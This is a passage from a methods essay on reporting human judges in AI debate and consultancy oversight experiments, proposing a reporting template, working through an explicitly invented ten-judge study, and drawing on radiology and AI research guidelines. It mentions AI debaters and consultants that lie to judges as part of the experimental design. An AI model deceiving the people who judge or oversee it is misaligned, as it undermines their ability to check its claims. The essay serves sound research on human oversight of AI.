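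The two studies gave judges very different evidence. Khan and colleagues' software checked every quotation against the story, so judges could trust that a verified quotation was real. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters both reliable sources and misinformation websites to cite, and judges could not read the sources. A practised judge may find it easy to compare two genuine quotations but be unable to tell which of two cited articles is false. The judges in the COVID-19 study also had strong opinions about the subject, which is unlikely for a question about an old science fiction story.

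The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* shows that the number of sessions judges complete can explain little about their results. Its participants answered 48 questions each and did no better than if they had simply deferred to GPT-4, but they had no opposing expert to point out GPT-4's mistakes. They also knew that GPT-4 was usually right, so trusting it was more reasonable than trusting a consultant in the other two studies.

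The first-time judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments improved by 16 points after a single debate. The judges in the COVID-19 study had more practice but improved less. The studies also used different questions and AI debaters, so this comparison doesn't show that practice makes judges worse.

To isolate the effect of experience, a team would have to assign recruits at random to different amounts of practice and test them all in the same weeks, on the same questions and with the same debaters. It could measure the effect of screening by sending a random group of recruits to the final test regardless of their screening scores.

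## What a study should report about its judges

Isolating the effect of screening or practice requires extra judges and sessions, but any team can describe the judges it already has. A full account of who the judges are and how each one performed takes only a page or two, which is little work compared with the over a thousand hours Khan and colleagues' annotators spent making judgements. Readers can then check whether the mix of judges could explain the result.

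### A reporting template

The first half of the template describes the judges.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Judges recruited, screened out and retained, with the screening rule | The results apply most directly to people who would pass the same screening |
| Sessions per judge under each protocol (median and range) | The same number of sessions provides less evidence when a few people judge most of them |
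| Share of each protocol's sessions held by the three busiest judges | If the share differs between protocols, the mix of judges may explain part of the gap |
| Experience at the first counted session, including pilots and other studies | People who are new to a study may not be new to judging |
| Feedback that judges received, and when | Judges who learn the right answers may improve in ways that real supervisors can't |
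| Judges who are also authors or debaters, and their sessions under each protocol | They may know what the team hopes to find or recognise an expert's habits |

The three busiest judges should be those with the most sessions overall. If a team picks the top three separately for each protocol, two different groups could each account for 40% of the sessions in their protocol, and readers would not see the imbalance in the table. A team that screens judges again between protocols, as Rahman and colleagues did, should give the numbers for each stage.

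The line about authors matters for the NYU study by Michael and colleagues, because six of its seven authors debated and judged. Two of the six also did the quantitative analysis, and two had developed the AI debater. Someone who has spent weeks adjusting GPT-4's instructions may find its lies easier to spot than a new recruit would. To see how much this could affect the AI results, readers need to know how many of the AI sessions the two developers judged.

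The second half of the template covers the results.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Pooled and judge-averaged accuracy under each protocol | A difference between them means that busy judges were better or worse than the others |
| Each judge's number of sessions and accuracy, with a 95% interval | Readers can see how much judges differ and how little evidence there is about some of them |
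| Every term in the statistical model, with its interval or variance | Other teams can use the variances to decide how many judges they need |
| Predicted accuracy at stated levels of experience | Readers can find the figure closest to the people they would employ |
| The gap between protocols after leaving out each judge in turn | Readers can see whether the result depends on one person |
| Session-level data with an anonymous code for each judge | Other researchers can check the analysis and try different models |

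Each row of the session-level data should give the judge, question, protocol, order, experts and decision, and for consultancy whether the consultant was honest. Readers can use these rows to resolve small discrepancies as well as large disputes. For example, Michael and colleagues count 154 human debates in their main results but 155 in an appendix. One session hardly changes the accuracy, but it could move the borderline p-value across the significance threshold.

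### The ten-judge study filled in

The invented study of two veterans and eight novices reported 84% accuracy for debate and 74% for consultancy, although no judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The table fills in the template for that study, with more invented details about recruitment, practice and authorship. The accuracies are expected values.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
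| Recruitment | 14 recruited, 4 screened out for low agreement with the others, 10 retained |
| Sessions per judge | Debate: median 5, range 5 to 30. Consultancy: median 11, range 5 to 12 |
| Share held by the three busiest judges | Debate: 65%. Consultancy: 22% |
| Experience at first counted session | 60 earlier sessions for two judges, none for eight |
| Feedback | None during the study |
| Authors who judged | The two veterans, with 60 debates and 10 consultancies |
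| Pooled accuracy | Debate: 84%. Consultancy: 74% |
| **Judge-averaged accuracy** | **Debate: 76%. Consultancy: 76%** |
| Each veteran's accuracy | Debate: 92% (77% to 98%). Consultancy: 92% (48% to 99%) |
| Each novice's accuracy | Debate: 72% (31% to 94%). Consultancy: 72% (about 43% to 90%) |
| Model with a fixed effect for each judge | Consultancy effect 0 in log-odds (−0.8 to 0.8) |
| Variance between judges, in log-odds | Overall skill: 0.36. Consultancy effect: 0 |
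| Predicted accuracy by experience | No earlier sessions: 72% under both protocols. 60 earlier sessions: 92% under both |
| Pooled gap with one judge left out | 7.5 points without either veteran, 10.4 without any one novice |
| Session-level data | 200 rows with judge codes |

The line for judge-averaged accuracy shows that the ten-point gap is false, because the gap disappears when each judge counts once. The line for the three busiest judges shows where it came from. Leaving out one judge at a time reveals much less here, because there are two veterans and at least one always remains.

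The study is also too small to prove the protocols equal, because the model's interval for the effect of consultancy includes −0.7, the NYU estimate. The table uses fixed effects for judges because, by a rough calculation, a model with random judge effects would typically still show a consultancy effect of about −0.3, half the false effect in the pooled figures.

### Guidelines in radiology and AI research

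Radiology has some of the most detailed guidance on reporting about readers, because manufacturers submit reader studies to regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, recommends that manufacturers describe the readers' qualifications, experience and training, justify the number of readers, and report confidence intervals that allow for differences between readers.

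The FDA also says that readers should represent the clinicians who will use the product, and warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not be representative. The same warning applies to judges recruited mainly from one university debate team. The clinicians who establish the correct diagnoses should not be readers in the same study. An oversight team could likewise bar anyone who chose or checked the questions from judging them.

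These recommendations are not binding, but US regulations require makers of some image-analysis software to describe testing methods they fixed in advance and to show that the software improves readers' performance.

The FDA guidance has no specific item for each reader's workload or individual results. Workload matters less in radiology because every reader usually interprets every image. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 51 reader studies and found this design in 47, although 23 of those did not state it explicitly. Oversight experiments need to report each judge's workload and individual results because some people judge many more sessions than others.

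Results for each judge are useful even when the judges have equal workloads. Dendumrongsup and colleagues found that 78% of the studies described the readers' experience and 75% gave results for each reader. In 11 studies, they could not tell whether a single reader or patient might have produced a significant result. Reporting on experience may have improved since then. All but one of the more recent studies covered by *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* gave the readers' level of experience, and 19 gave it in years for individual readers.

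Guidelines for AI research focus more on how researchers recruit and treat people. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) describes a checklist from the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its five items on human annotators cover their instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval, and demographic and geographic characteristics. A team could complete all five without disclosing that two annotators had labelled most of the data, or how often each annotator was right.

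*Human participants in AI research* (2023) recommends reporting where participants came from and how the researchers sampled them, because both affect whether the results apply to other people. It also covers independent ethical review and whether participants knew the purpose of the study.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. A developer that compares a model with people must at least state how many took part and their qualifications, including experts' fields and their education or professional experience. To meet the full standard, it must also say how it recruited the participants. These participants take the test instead of judging someone else's arguments, but the reason for describing them is similar. Readers learn little from a claim that a model beats experts if they don't know who the experts were.

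The judge template would add workload, practice and individual accuracy to these guidelines. It wouldn't replace them, because it omits pay, consent and instructions, which can also affect the results. For example, badly paid or confused judges may make more mistakes.

### Judge codes in a small team

Publishing each judge's record could embarrass people who performed badly, and replacing names with codes offers little protection in a small group. Michael and colleagues thank nine of their hired debaters by name in the NYU dataset's public record. Six authors also judged, so at least 15 of the 19 participants are publicly known. Colleagues could identify the only master's student from a description of the student's background.

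Participants could also identify one another, because they learned after each NYU session who had taken part. If a dataset lists judge codes beside recognisable questions, a participant who remembers one session can find its row, learn the judge's code and look up that judge's other decisions.

Reporting experience in broad bands makes individual judges harder to identify. One radiology study in the review of AI-assisted diagnosis had four readers, with 35, 26, 5 and 5 years of experience, and colleagues could probably recognise the first two. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* divided its 17 readers into three grades, with at least four people in each. An oversight team could use bands such as 0, 1 to 20, and more than 20 earlier sessions, and merge any band of fewer than four judges with a neighbouring one. It can still fit its own models to the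 exact counts.

Bands don't hide how busy a judge was during the study, because anyone can count the rows with the same code. They also don't work in the ten-judge study. The veteran band would contain only two people, and merging it with the novices would hide the difference that matters. In such cases, the team can publish the summary lines and share the full rows only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Judge-averaged accuracy and the share of judgments made by the three busiest judges reveal little about any individual but are enough to reveal the false gap.

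For public data, a team can replace dates with session order and questions with random codes, then release the transcripts separately without judge codes. This makes it harder to match a remembered session to a row, but other researchers can no longer study how a judge's questions relate to that judge's accuracy. Before judges start, the team should tell them what it will publish and ask for their consent.

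### Judges with few sessions

A judge who is right in four of five sessions has a 95% interval for accuracy from about 38% to 96%. Leaving out the interval makes the evidence look stronger than it is, even though some researchers may feel that such a wide interval is useless or will mislead readers into treating the judge as average.

The method of calculating the interval matters for small counts. For a judge with five correct decisions out of five, the simplest formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which allows for small samples, runs from 57% to 100%. The ten-judge table uses the Wilson interval.

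A plot can show each judge's raw accuracy and interval beside the estimate after partial pooling, with judges ordered by number of sessions. Ordering them by accuracy would draw attention to the judges at the top and bottom, who are often there partly by luck. About one in 20 correctly calculated 95% intervals will miss the judge's true accuracy, which is about one miss on average in a study with 19 judges.

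Teams shouldn't drop judges with few sessions after seeing the results. If a study needs a minimum, perhaps because the first few sessions are training, the team should set it in advance and report how many judges fell below it.

### Choosing among many analyses

More analyses give a team more chances to find a result it likes. Suppose the team can choose among three models and two ways of counting experience, and can include or exclude judges with fewer than five sessions. That makes 12 combinations. If the protocols were equally good and the 12 results were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. The results share sessions, so the real chance is lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

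This is a realistic concern. In some of the radiology studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed, the main measure did not improve significantly, and the researchers cited other outcomes instead as proof of benefit.

A fixed template limits a team's freedom to choose which analyses to report, if the team fills in every line whatever the results. The team then has to report judge-averaged accuracy alongside pooled accuracy. If it shows the results with one judge left out, it also has to show the results of leaving out each of the others in turn.

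The team also needs to choose its main analysis before seeing the data. The FDA calls advance specification "a key factor for obtaining consistent and convincing scientific evidence" and recommends that manufacturers state their hypotheses, their criteria for success and what they will do if a test's assumptions fail. An oversight team can put a similar dated plan in a public registry. The plan should cover screening, the number of judges and sessions, how to count experience, and the model for estimating the headline gap. It should also name a simpler model to use if the first one fails to converge, as happened in *Confirmation bias*.

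It is harder to register an analysis in advance when the experiment is still changing. Michael and colleagues developed consultancy only after months of debates, and they attribute the uneven design partly to the limits of "researcher foresight". A plan made at the start could not have specified the comparison that became their main result. But before the first consultancy, they could have registered an amendment stating how they would compare consultancies with the debates already collected. Readers would then know that the team had seen some of the debate results when it chose the analysis.

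Researchers can still report patterns they didn't expect, such as the large variation between judges who worked with AI consultants at NYU, as long as they label them as exploratory. A registered plan can also be poor. If the ten-judge team had registered pooled accuracy as its only measure, it would have reported a false ten-point gap even if it followed its plan exactly.
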